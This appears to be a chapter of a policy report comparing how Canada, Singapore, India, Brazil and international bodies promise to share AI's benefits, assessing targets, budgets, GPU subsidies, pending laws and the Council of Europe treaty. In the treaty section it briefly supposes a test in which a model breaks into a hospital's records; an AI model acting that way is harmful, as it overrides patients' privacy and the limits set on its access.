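The governments of Canada and Singapore, which have no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, expect people to benefit from AI mainly by using it. They therefore promise training, affordable computing and help for firms that want to adopt AI. Both also promise that the gains will reach everyone, but most of their targets are for numbers of users, courses or firms. A country could meet such targets without making most of its people better off.

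### Canada's argument from trust to benefit

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known as AI for All, on 4 June 2026. In a statement quoted by Daily Hive, he said the question was whether AI would "improve the lives of all Canadians or benefit only a few".

The Canadian government reasons that Canadians cannot benefit from AI until they use it, and won't use it until they trust it. Its strategy therefore begins with protection from harm. It then adds skills and jobs, so that ordinary people share in the gains, and computing infrastructure under Canadian control, so that the gains stay in the country.

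Canada ranks 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI and 44th on AI training and literacy, according to a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne. Among Canadians, 34 percent call AI good for society, 36 percent call it harmful, and half see it as a threat to humanity. Business adoption is also low. Only 12 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and about 8 percent of small and medium-sized firms have adopted it, compared with 26 percent in Germany. The government wants 60 percent of businesses to use AI by 2034.

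Low trust may not explain low adoption. Canada ranks 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37 percent, by the government's own figures. The two rankings cover different sets of countries, but they suggest that many people use AI without trusting it much. Among firms that don't use AI, 78 percent say they can't see how it would benefit their goods or services, which is a doubt about usefulness rather than trust. The Government of Canada replies that people have started using AI but have not built it confidently into their work, because low trust and low literacy hold them back. That is plausible for a hospital or a bank, where mistakes can have serious consequences, but less so for a bakery that has no use for AI.

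Low trust in AI is also a problem only if AI deserves more trust than it gets. A literacy course might make people less afraid of a chatbot without making the chatbot any safer. Osman (2026) reports that critics complain the strategy puts no guardrails around AI, and finds that most of the strategy's safeguards lack detail. The subject was painful in Canada at the time because the perpetrator of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had had troubling conversations with ChatGPT.

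### Sums, dates, laws and aims

AI for All contains dozens of "key actions", some of which commit the government much more firmly than others. All sums are in Canadian dollars.

| Kind of promise | Examples |
|---|---|
| A sum and a date | $50 million over five years to modernise the national Job Bank with AI matching |
| A sum but no date | $200 million for a first "mission", in health; $700 million for small firms' computing; $500 million for regional adoption programmes; $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
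| A date but no sum | A public supercomputer by 2031; up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031; 60 percent business adoption by 2034 |
| A new law | A fundamental right to privacy in dealings with companies; online safety rules, including for chatbots and deepfakes |
| Only an aim | Trusted AI agents for all post-secondary students; a certificate for trustworthy AI products; protection of elections from AI-made misinformation |

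The Job Bank is the only key action with both a sum and a date, and its money comes from the 2025 budget. CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026) calls the strategy "light on timelines and details". The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, describes it as a five-year plan, so the undated sums probably cover five years. However, a hospital can't tell from the strategy when any money will arrive.

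Riehl (2026), in *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*, puts the strategy's total spending at $2.3 billion, and Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* (2026) reaches a similar figure by adding up the items. About $1.8 billion supports companies and the commercialisation of research, through subsidised computing (which India also offers), growth capital and help with adoption. Health projects get $400 million, including the mission, and the AI Safety Institute gets about 2 percent of the total. Spending on companies can serve the public if the companies make something people need, but most Canadians would benefit indirectly, as customers or employees.

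The missions programme is the part of the strategy most directly about the public good. Each mission is supposed to gather researchers, companies and governments around a national problem, with "clear, measurable targets". The health mission is meant to widen access to family doctors, shorten emergency room waits, prevent avoidable visits and reduce doctors' paperwork, but the strategy sets no figures for these goals. The mission also depends on the provinces, which run Canada's hospitals, and the federal government cannot simply order them to take part.

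The government has been quicker with legislation. Karadeglija (2026), in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, reports that ministers introduced two bills in the last two weeks before Parliament's summer break, one to keep children under 16 off social media and one on privacy. The privacy bill is Bill C-36 (Wallis, 2026, *Canada rewrites the rules on AI privacy with Bill C-36*). It would update the law on how companies handle personal data, and Global News' *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data* adds that the government wanted it to protect children's data. Neither bill had become law when the break began, so they had not yet given anyone enforceable rights.

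An earlier attempt, Bill C-27, combined privacy reform with what would have been Canada's first AI law, but it died in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Its AI part would have put duties on the companies behind "high-impact" systems, and AI for All announces no replacement for that part. *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), from NUPGE, a federation of public-sector unions, argues that without strong legislation the only winners will be private equity firms. The government says that safety rules help adoption and that it is writing them, but its bills deal more with privacy and online harm than with workers' bargaining power.

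### Singapore's public good

*Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) is built around the slogan "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World". Its two goals are "excellence", which means leading in selected areas of AI, and "empowerment", which means enabling people, businesses and communities to use AI with confidence. The strategy also calls for AI to be "the great equaliser", though the technology may favour people who already have capital and skills.

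Singapore's government mostly uses "public good" to mean a good purpose, much as China does. But two of the strategy's 15 actions come close to the economists' reasoning, in which the state pays for what no single buyer would fund, as with Bob and Sally's radio station. The state reserves a small share of the country's AI chips for projects that serve the public good, and it helps such projects get data, especially when they match national priorities but are "not commercially attractive".

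Singapore has also shared language models with "the World". AI Singapore, a national research programme, developed SEA-LION, a family of models trained on Southeast Asian languages that commercial developers had neglected. The models and their training data are open source. The Government of Singapore counted more than 60 deployments across the region by May 2026, and the Indonesian technology group GoTo used SEA-LION as the base for its own model. Anyone with a suitable computer can copy the models, so they are a public good in the economists' sense too. AI Singapore plans to extend its library of language data beyond Southeast Asia, starting with languages of the Global South.

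The 2023 strategy's main weakness is vagueness. Glenn (2025), a research assistant at Purdue University's AI governance lab, finds that it relies largely on general language. It did set one clear numerical target, 15,000 AI practitioners.

### The worry about a K-shaped economy

The government updated the strategy on 20 May 2026. By then, three-quarters of Singapore's workforce used AI, and the country ranked second in the world in a Microsoft report on AI diffusion. Between 2023 and 2024, AI adoption rose from 4.2 to 14.5 percent among small and medium-sized firms and from 44 to 62.5 percent among larger ones.

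But the update warns of "K-shaped outcomes", in which a small group of businesses, workers and countries pulls far ahead while the rest struggle to keep up. Citing McKinsey, the government notes that most businesses are still experimenting and relatively few have earned returns across the whole company.

Singapore's main response is the National AI Council, which it set up in February 2026 with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong as chair. The council must build the country's AI capabilities, speed up adoption across the economy and make Singapore a leading AI hub, so that people and businesses broadly share the benefits. It also oversees four national missions in sectors that produce around 40 percent of Singapore's output.

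| Mission | What it is meant to deliver |
|---|---|
| Advanced manufacturing | Faster product development, more efficient processes and supply chains |
| Financial services | Tools against financial crime, better financial management, trials of new cross-border payments |
| Connectivity | Automated and safe air traffic management, a port that handles more cargo, easier travel in the city |
| Healthcare | Help with diagnosis and clinical decisions, better use of staff and equipment, personal health guidance for patients |

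The update sets no numbers or dates for these results, so the council can report progress on healthcare without showing that patients waited less or lived longer. A prime minister who chairs the council can make ministries cooperate, but the update doesn't provide for an outside body to judge how well the council has done.

The missions also favour sectors in which Singapore is already strong, so on their own they might mainly help businesses and workers who are already doing well. Several other programmes are meant for those who are falling behind. Over three years, the government will help 10,000 enterprises move from experiments to everyday use of AI, and 100,000 workers become "AI bilingual", meaning that they know their own field and can apply AI in it. People who take selected courses get six months of free access to premium AI tools. A council of government, unions and employers will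 support workers whose jobs are at risk.

These programmes are useful but small. Singapore has more than 300,000 small and medium-sized firms, so 10,000 is about 3 percent of them. The worker programme starts with accountants and lawyers, who are rarely the people most at risk of being left behind. It makes sense to begin where AI is already useful, and the government calls the workers it trains "pathfinders" for everybody else. But cleaners and bus drivers will have to wait to see whether the programme helps them. Free access to the tools also ends after six months, and people who can't afford a subscription are the most likely to stop using them then.

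Singapore has no general AI law either. Most of its rules for AI are voluntary frameworks and guidance for particular sectors. The government is assessing whether it needs a law that covers all sectors, and says it won't hesitate to legislate "where necessary and effective". It says the voluntary approach lets it test its assumptions first. That is reasonable for technical standards, where a premature rule could be wrong, but a voluntary framework gives no additional claim to a worker who loses a job to AI.

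### What adoption targets measure

An adoption target measures only whether firms use AI. A Canadian firm counts towards the 60 percent even if it gets nothing from the AI system it buys, or uses AI to dismiss half its staff. A firm that tries AI and decides against it for good reason counts as a failure. *An AI strategy for users, not builders*, from Build Canada, a policy group founded by technology entrepreneurs, argues that such a target measures Canada as a consumer of AI. The group contrasts it with a goal such as cutting healthcare waits by 90 percent, which would require Canadians to build new data systems and institutions. It credits the government for the missions programme, which is closer to this kind of goal.

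Lawrence Zhang, who heads policy at a Canadian centre of the American think tank ITIF, takes a friendlier view and supports the target because Canada invents a lot of AI but uses little of it. But he doubts that the measures match the problem, since most firms that don't use AI say they can't see what it would do for them, and a subsidy makes a tool cheaper without making it more useful. In the worst case, firms would adopt AI to get the subsidy, and Canada would approach its target while productivity barely changed. The C.D. Howe Institute doesn't predict whether the strategy will raise the country's productive capability or end up as just a subsidy. It thinks the outcome depends on laws, contracts and programmes that the government has yet to write.

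Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, defended the policy in a BetaKit interview, *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI* (Nichols, 2026). He said that "distribution matters" and that the government doesn't want only early adopters to benefit. He compared AI with rural broadband, the public broadcaster, and the pencils and erasers that governments once bought for schools.

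The comparison works well for access. A student in a remote northern town gains something from free training and a good AI agent, even if the student chooses not to use the agent much. The comparison works less well for business adoption, because the employer decides whether to adopt AI and may keep the gains. Schools also test whether children can read, which is a better measure of their work than the number of pencils they hand out.

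A better argument for the target is that Statistics Canada can measure adoption every year, while effects on health or wages may take a decade to appear and will be mixed with the effects of other causes. AI's benefits can't be large if almost no firms use it, so adoption is a reasonable early indicator, provided that the government also checks whether the benefits follow. In Singapore, adoption rose quickly, but the government still found that returns were uneven.

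AI for All contains an example of a better measure. St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto uses a system called CHARTWatch to warn staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. According to a study in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, unexpected deaths on the ward fell by 26 percent after the hospital began using it. Other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the fall, but unexpected deaths are an outcome that patients care about. The government describes shared prosperity as gains that reach "paychecks, not just profits". An equivalent measure for that goal would be wages in firms that adopt AI with public money. The strategy promises to study AI's effects on society and the labour market, but doesn't make any of the subsidies depend on the results.

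The other economic targets have similar problems. The strategy promises "up to" 250,000 jobs, which any smaller number would also satisfy, but elsewhere it gives the same projection as "over 250,000". Neither figure comes with an estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate, and Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* lists the effect on jobs among the gaps. The government also hopes for a 3 percent rise in GDP, worth nearly $200 billion. Canada produces a little over $3 trillion a year, so 3 percent would be roughly $100 billion, and the larger figure presumably covers several years.

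Neither government faces a penalty if it misses its targets. Canada's government will keep reviewing its own plan, and voters can punish it at an election, but the elections due in 2029 and 2033 both come before the 2034 deadline for the main target.

### Two strategies without superintelligence

Neither AI for All nor Singapore's 2026 update contains the words "superintelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or "loss of control". Singapore's 2023 strategy mentions "fears around the loss of control and existential risks" at the far end of a range of concerns, and says only that Singapore is open to all perspectives. None of the strategy's 15 actions refers to superintelligence or AGI.

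Both governments treat advanced AI as a matter for safety researchers and keep it separate from their plans for sharing the benefits. AI for All praises LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is developing AI to oversee other companies' AI agents. It also promises support for Canadian models with safety "at their core", but does not specify an amount. Singapore brought together more than 100 safety experts from 11 countries in April 2025 to agree on research priorities, and held a second meeting in May 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, which published Principle 23.

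The focus on access, skills and adoption is defensible up to a point. Neither country builds the most capable models, and a ministry that trains accountants has to teach them with tools they can use now. If progress is slow, training and adoption will probably do a lot of good.

The omission is harder to defend in Canada's case, because the government makes trust its "north star" and reports that half the population sees AI as a threat to humanity. It treats that fear mainly as a sign of low trust and literacy. Some of these people may be misinformed, but others share the worries of Bengio, whom the strategy celebrates. A literacy course won't reassure them unless the government also has a plan to show them.

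Superintelligence would also undermine both countries' plans to spread the gains through skills and jobs, which pay only as long as employers need people. If machines could do almost all work more cheaply, the 60 percent target might be easy to reach while wages fell, and a newly "AI bilingual" accountant in Singapore would be competing with software that could do the accounting alone. Income would go to the owners of the machines, as Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn expected.

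One Canadian measure could still help in that situation. A new $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund may sometimes take shares in promising AI companies, partly so that Canadians "share the dividends" of their success. A claim on profits doesn't depend on anyone having a job. But the fund is small. If it spent all its money on shares and they rose tenfold, they would be worth $5 billion, or about $120 for each Canadian, and the strategy doesn't specify that any of this would be paid to them.

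## India and Brazil: benefit as a share in the technology

The governments of India and Brazil want their people to build AI as well as use it, whereas Canada and Singapore mainly want theirs to use it. India and Brazil think a country that only rents AI from foreign companies will have little say in what it does. Both have promised public money for computing power and home-grown models. India has delivered more of this so far, while Brazil has come closer to passing a general AI law.

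### The New Delhi summit

India used the slogan "AI for All" in its 2018 national strategy, eight years before Canada did, and News Station's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Adopts New Delhi Declaration Backed by 88 Nations* (2026) still describes it as India's vision. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit. Nolan (2026) notes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in the Global South. Its motto, *Sarvajan Hitaya, Sarvajan Sukhaya*, means "welfare for all, happiness of all". An older Buddhist phrase wishes the same for "the many", so the motto makes the larger promise, to benefit everyone, where the Asilomar principles mix up the two.

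The Bletchley summit had focused on serious risks. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the New Delhi meeting as a decisive shift towards spreading AI's benefits. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with the belief that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". It covers seven subjects, including skills, energy use and access to computing resources, with at least one initiative for each. For example, a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is meant to promote access to basic AI resources, and a Trusted AI Commons collects safety tools and benchmarks that anyone may use.

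The signers mostly "take note of" these initiatives. In diplomacy, taking note of a document means neither approving it nor promising to follow it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short text, which doesn't require any government to supply anything and sets no sums, deadlines or penalties.

That probably explains why so many signed. The published list has 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development, but Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all signed. The American signature is consistent with Kratsios's rejection of global AI governance at the same summit, since the declaration gives no one any authority. Its main use is rhetorical, because a poorer country can now remind the richer signers that they recognised the importance of affordable access.

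### Subsidised chips in India

The IndiaAI Mission is a much more concrete promise. India's cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 103.7 billion and a target of at least 10,000 processors, according to the OECD. At the exchange rate in Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026), the budget is about $1.1 billion, or less than a dollar per Indian over five years. By March 2026 the government had signed up suppliers for 38,231 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

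The government has cloud companies bid to supply the chips instead of buying them itself, and the lowest bid for each type of chip sets the price. The government pays up to 40 percent of the bill for eligible users, including start-ups, universities and public bodies, according to a parliamentary answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025). It can pay the whole bill for companies selected to build large "foundation" models, as Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports.

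Ministers usually quote a price of Rs 65 (70 US cents) an hour, but that average includes fairly weak chips. A developer training a language model would probably want Nvidia's H100. The official price list, IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, put eight H100s at Rs 1,224 an hour in March 2026, or Rs 153 each. Taking off 40 percent leaves Rs 92, the same price a minister gave parliament in July 2025, according to The Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*.

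Suppose a university lab wants to train a small language model from scratch on 64 H100s running for 25 days. That takes 38,400 chip-hours, close to the average grant under the Mission. The table's market rate is the price of actual rentals in October, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Where the lab rents | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the job |
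|---|---|---|
| World market | $2.74 | $105,000 |
| IndiaAI, without the subsidy | $1.65 | $63,000 |
| IndiaAI, with the full subsidy | $0.99 | $38,000 |

The lab saves about $67,000, or 64 percent. The low bids account for $42,000 of this and the subsidy for $25,000. Suppliers may not be able to keep their prices that low. Officials told Business Standard that the companies would have to charge foreign customers more (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

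### Who has used them

Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 came from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and small firms, 31 from academics and five from students. Five months later the total was 237 projects, which shared 9.3 million chip-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

That is surprisingly little, since all 38,231 processors running day and night could supply 9.3 million hours in about ten days. The total probably leaves out the foundation-model builders, because one of them, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s, enough to use that many hours in about three months. But a senior official told Business Standard in October that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to let suppliers rent their chips to customers anywhere in the world until Indian demand picks up. It is also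 adding 10,000 GPUs and will buy five years of computing time on them in advance, which is a good use of money only if demand arrives before the chips are out of date.

Spending has been slow too. By 9 February 2026, nearly two years into the programme, the Mission had received about Rs 4 billion, or 4 percent of its budget, according to veda.ng (2026), an independent site that cites a parliamentary answer.

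Low prices alone evidently don't attract users. People who run or use such systems complained to Singh (2026), in interviews for *India's AI compute race*, about seven-day limits on leases, uncertain prices and a shortage of good data. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, said that even 50,000 H100s "will not save you" if there is too little text in Indian languages to train on.

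*Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) argues against the Mission's whole design. Compute takes more than 40 percent of the budget, although large companies around the world are already competing to make it cheaper. Nobody abroad has the same reason to collect recordings of India's smaller languages, so the paper argues that public money would achieve more if spent on those. The argument is persuasive in the long run, but a researcher with a project this year can't wait for prices to fall, and the rental price of an H100 rose 4.6 percent in the month to mid-October. The Mission does have a data platform, AIKosh, which held 7,541 datasets by February 2026, according to the PIB, the government's press office.

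Subbarao and Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY also disagree about who should get the chips. Subbarao, who worries that a first-come, first-served system favours institutions that are good at writing applications, would reserve a basic allowance for researchers working on Indian languages and safety. Balaji would concentrate the chips on "a few deserving players", because scale matters so much for frontier models. His approach gives India a better chance of building a strong model of its own, while Subbarao's is closer to the idea of a shared facility.

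Most Indians will benefit only if somebody builds something useful with the chips. The government reports that 20 AI tools are in use in public institutions, and it has selected 20 proposals for foundation models. The applicants keep the intellectual property, so taxpayers may fund a model and then have to pay to use it. However, the government has put some of the finished models on public platforms.

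### Brazil's plan for the good of all

Brazil's plan for 2024 to 2028 has the most explicit title of any national strategy, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, which the science ministry (MCTI) translates as "AI for the Good of All" in its *Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2025). La Nación's *Brasil prevé invertir USD 4.000 millones en plan de inteligencia artificial* put the plan's cost at $4.1 billion, nearly four times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, though Brazil has about a seventh of India's population. The aims in *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), an early presentation of the plan, include training workers on a large scale and building one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers, powered by renewable energy. The table combines figures from that presentation with later ones from MCTI's *Plano IA para o Bem de Todos*.

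| Heading | Planned spending (reais) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with immediate impact | 435 million | 2% |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 billion | 25% |
| Training and spreading knowledge of AI | 1.15 billion | 5% |
| Better public services | 1.96 billion | 8% |
| Innovation in business | 13.79 billion | 59% |
| Regulation and governance | 103 million | 0.4% |
| Total | 23.23 billion | |

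Public services and training, the two headings that most obviously serve everyone, make up 13 percent of the total. A single item under business innovation, AI for the government's industrial policy, accounts for R$9.1 billion, according to a Brazilian government list of actions.

More than half of the plan's money, R$12.72 billion, is credit that companies will have to repay, according to the ministry's list of sources. Another R$5.57 billion is grants from the national science fund. Only R$2.9 billion comes from the rest of the federal budget, and that amount must be confirmed each year. A loan to a factory may well be worthwhile, but the public benefits only from the lower interest and whatever the factory does with the AI, which is a good deal less than R$9.1 billion of free services.

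All of these sums are allocations, and the published breakdowns don't show how much the government has paid out, so Brazilians can't use them to check whether the plan is on schedule. But the science committee of the Senado Federal (2025) has begun an evaluation, with a hearing in October 2025 on what AI policy does for development and the population's wellbeing.

### The bill and its rights

Unlike the plan, bill PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, would give people a legal claim. According to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024), the bill sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does, based on how they affect people's lives and fundamental rights.

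The Senate's text would give anyone affected by an AI system the right to know in advance that they are dealing with one, the right to privacy and the right not to be unlawfully discriminated against. People affected by a high-risk system could also demand an explanation, contest the decision and ask a human to review it. If a bank's software refused a shopkeeper a loan, for example, the bank would have to explain why and let a person review the case. Companies that broke the law could be fined up to R$50 million per violation. The bill is clear about who must act and what happens if they don't, but it mainly offers protection.

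The bill reached the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023) and has stalled there. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he had an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text, had not finished his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026). Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). If the Chamber changes the text, the Senate has to vote again.

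Business is divided over the bill. The industry federation of Minas Gerais, FIEMG (2025), complains that the lack of a specific law creates legal uncertainty, while an opinion piece in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argues that the bill could make companies' position less predictable. In June, a Chamber committee approved a narrower consumer bill that also includes human review, as well as audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

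### Does access give a country a say?

Both governments think the common good requires giving people access to AI and a say in it, as well as protecting them from it. India's press office contrasts the Mission with countries where a few corporations own the advanced infrastructure and so influence who gets to innovate. When President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva received Brazil's plan, he stressed technological sovereignty and wanted less dependence on large global firms. China's training places and the UN's capacity-building proposals would provide help from outside, but India and Brazil want capacity they control.

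A computing service open to any university or small firm is a shared facility like a public library, so it can count as part of the common good. Laws that stop foreign companies from selling harmful products can't make them build useful ones. A company in California has little commercial reason to make a good model for the several million people who speak Santali, an Indian language, but a subsidised lab in Jharkhand might build one.

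But a lab that rents H100s for Rs 92 an hour has no influence over what Nvidia designs next, what it charges or where the US government lets it sell. In the Mission's first round of bidding, at least 77 percent of the processors were Nvidia's, and Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) found that most of the country's large AI projects use the company's chips. The other manufacturers on the list are AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. Having several suppliers protects India if one raises its prices, but it would not protect against a US export ban, because all five are American.

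Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* notes that GPUs come primarily from one country, and Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* reports that India aims to have its own within two years. India could probably design one in that time, but manufacturing is harder. Tata's planned chip factory in Gujarat will make chips at 28 nanometres and above, several generations behind the process used for the H100, so India would still need a foreign factory to make a competitive GPU. Brazil doesn't make advanced GPUs either and would have to import them for its supercomputer.

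India also depends on foreign models. The language models listed in IndiaAI's price list as examples of what customers might run on each chip are Meta's Llama, Nvidia's Nemotron, France's Mixtral and China's Qwen. Many Indian start-ups adapt such models because training their own would cost too much. This dependence is less worrying because users keep the models they have downloaded. Sarvam has also released a model with 105 billion parameters. It is much smaller than China's largest open models, but a farmer asking about a crop disease in Marathi may care more about how well the model understands the language.

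Complete independence would be an unreasonable test, since even the United States relies on Taiwanese factories. In a trade dispute, the chips already in Indian data centres would keep working and the engineers who learned on them would keep their skills, but India would be vulnerable a few years later, when it needed replacements. The argument from access therefore justifies spending on skills, data and some domestic computing, but the spending so far gives India and Brazil only slightly more control over the technology.

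### Superintelligence

The New Delhi declaration mentions neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence. Its paragraph on security recommends voluntary measures by industry and a better understanding of "potential security aspects". The IndiaAI Mission has a pillar for safe and trusted AI, with 13 projects under way in March 2026. In Brazil, *IA para o Bem de Todos*, another presentation of the plan, defines AI to include systems that learn from large amounts of data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The largest safety item in the published list of governance actions is R$40 million for a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI. This work is useful for the systems Indians and Brazilians use now, but it is not a plan for superintelligence.

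Superintelligence would strengthen the case for giving these countries a say, because their 1.7 billion people would share the risk. But subsidised chips would be a weak way to get that say. If an American or Chinese company built the first superintelligence, 38,000 rented processors would give India no control over it, although engineers trained on them could help the government understand what it was negotiating about. India and Brazil could use their seats in the G20 to ask for access as well as safety in Burnham's Manchester Compact. The compact's element on beneficial use is the obvious place for that request.

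## The United Nations and other international bodies

Since 2019, several international bodies have made promises to all humanity. They usually name wider beneficiaries than the strategies of national governments, which answer to their own citizens. Only one of the international texts is a treaty, and it is not yet in force. It covers protection from harm rather than sharing the gains.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

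The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI in May 2024, and countries outside Europe may join. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning.

The convention requires each state to make sure that its public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each state must also assess risks, keep records on systems that could seriously affect people's rights, offer a way to complain, and consider whether to ban some uses. If a government's software refused a family a residence permit, for example, the family should get enough information to contest the refusal.

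The exceptions matter a great deal, because they cover much of what frontier developers do.

| Activity | How the convention treats it |
|---|---|
| AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | The full duties apply |
| AI used by other private companies | The state must address the risks, but may choose its own measures instead of the convention's rules |
| National security | A state may exempt it, though other international law still applies |
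| National defence | Outside the convention |
| Research and development before release | Outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

Declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* show that states have chosen different ways to deal with private companies under the convention. The EU will apply the convention to companies through its AI Act, so European companies get few if any new duties. Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention's research exception is narrower than it looks. A test in which a model broke into a hospital's records would probably fall within the convention because it would interfere with the patients' privacy.

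The Council of Europe lists 21 signatories to its AI convention, including all members of the G7, although France, Germany and Italy have signed only through the EU. The EU is the only signatory known to have ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must be by Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Only one ratification was on record at the start of September, so the convention is very unlikely to take effect before 2027.

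The three members will probably have to come from outside the EU. Britain, which signed in 2024, could be one of them. Burnham wants an international agreement before he passes a British AI law. Ratifying this one would be a start, though it would do little to change how companies train frontier models.

Once the convention is in force, each party must report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations, but it can't fine a government. The convention doesn't require any country to share AI or the money made from it.

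### Agreed texts without legal force

Governments promise more in texts that aren't legally binding. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the first principle, on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, everyone who builds or uses AI should seek good outcomes for people and the planet, including less inequality. This is a better aim than growth alone, but the OECD hasn't specified how much inequality should fall, or by when.

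UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, went furthest on sharing the benefits of AI. Its 193 members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Under it, the most technologically advanced countries have "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced" to ensure that these benefits are shared. The recommendation is more direct about who must act than the national strategies are.

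A country can adopt an international text on AI without changing much. China adopted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which calls for solidarity and opposes using AI for mass surveillance, but its police still use facial recognition on a very large scale. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026, so the country with most of the frontier developers will soon be outside the organisation.

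In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States proposed the first, which encouraged countries to help poorer ones gain access to AI. A few months later, China proposed the second, on building up developing countries' AI skills and infrastructure.

The Global Digital Compact followed in September 2024, as part of a wider UN agreement called the Pact for the Future. One of the compact's five objectives is better international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity". It also asked the UN secretary-general for options for voluntary funding of AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. UN News (2025) reported the adoption of a later UN document that called for faster action on digital divides. About a third of the world's people still had no internet access, so they couldn't use even a free chatbot.

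With no court to enforce these texts, reporting is the main check on whether governments follow them.

| Text | What states report |
|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Nothing on a fixed date; an OECD committee reviews how countries apply them |
| UNESCO Recommendation | The measures they have taken, every four years |
| General Assembly resolutions of 2024 | Nothing regular |
| Global Digital Compact | Nothing regular; a UN meeting is to review overall progress in 2027 |

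Governments write their own reports to UNESCO. A ministry could list ten training schemes without showing that anyone found a better job afterwards, and a rich country could describe its own AI laws at length but leave out solidarity. The reports are still useful to journalists and opposition parties, who can compare them with what the government spent.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

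The Compact led to two new UN bodies, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the remaining 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

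In a preliminary report presented in July, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). In November it published a brief on building AI capacity, which allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes. AI models still perform far worse in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles, and can be less safe in them. The panel therefore sees value in countries testing AI in their own languages. For example, a health ministry in Port-au-Prince could find out in a week that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Haitian Creole, which its American developer might never notice.

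The UN's AI panel assesses existing research in an annual report. It has no power to test a model, demand a developer's documents or tell governments what to do. The UN's climate panel has similar limits, and its reports still gave negotiators a shared set of facts. But climate scientists work largely from measurements that anyone can check, whereas the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. The AI panel can assess that evidence only if the companies publish it or choose to show it to panel members.

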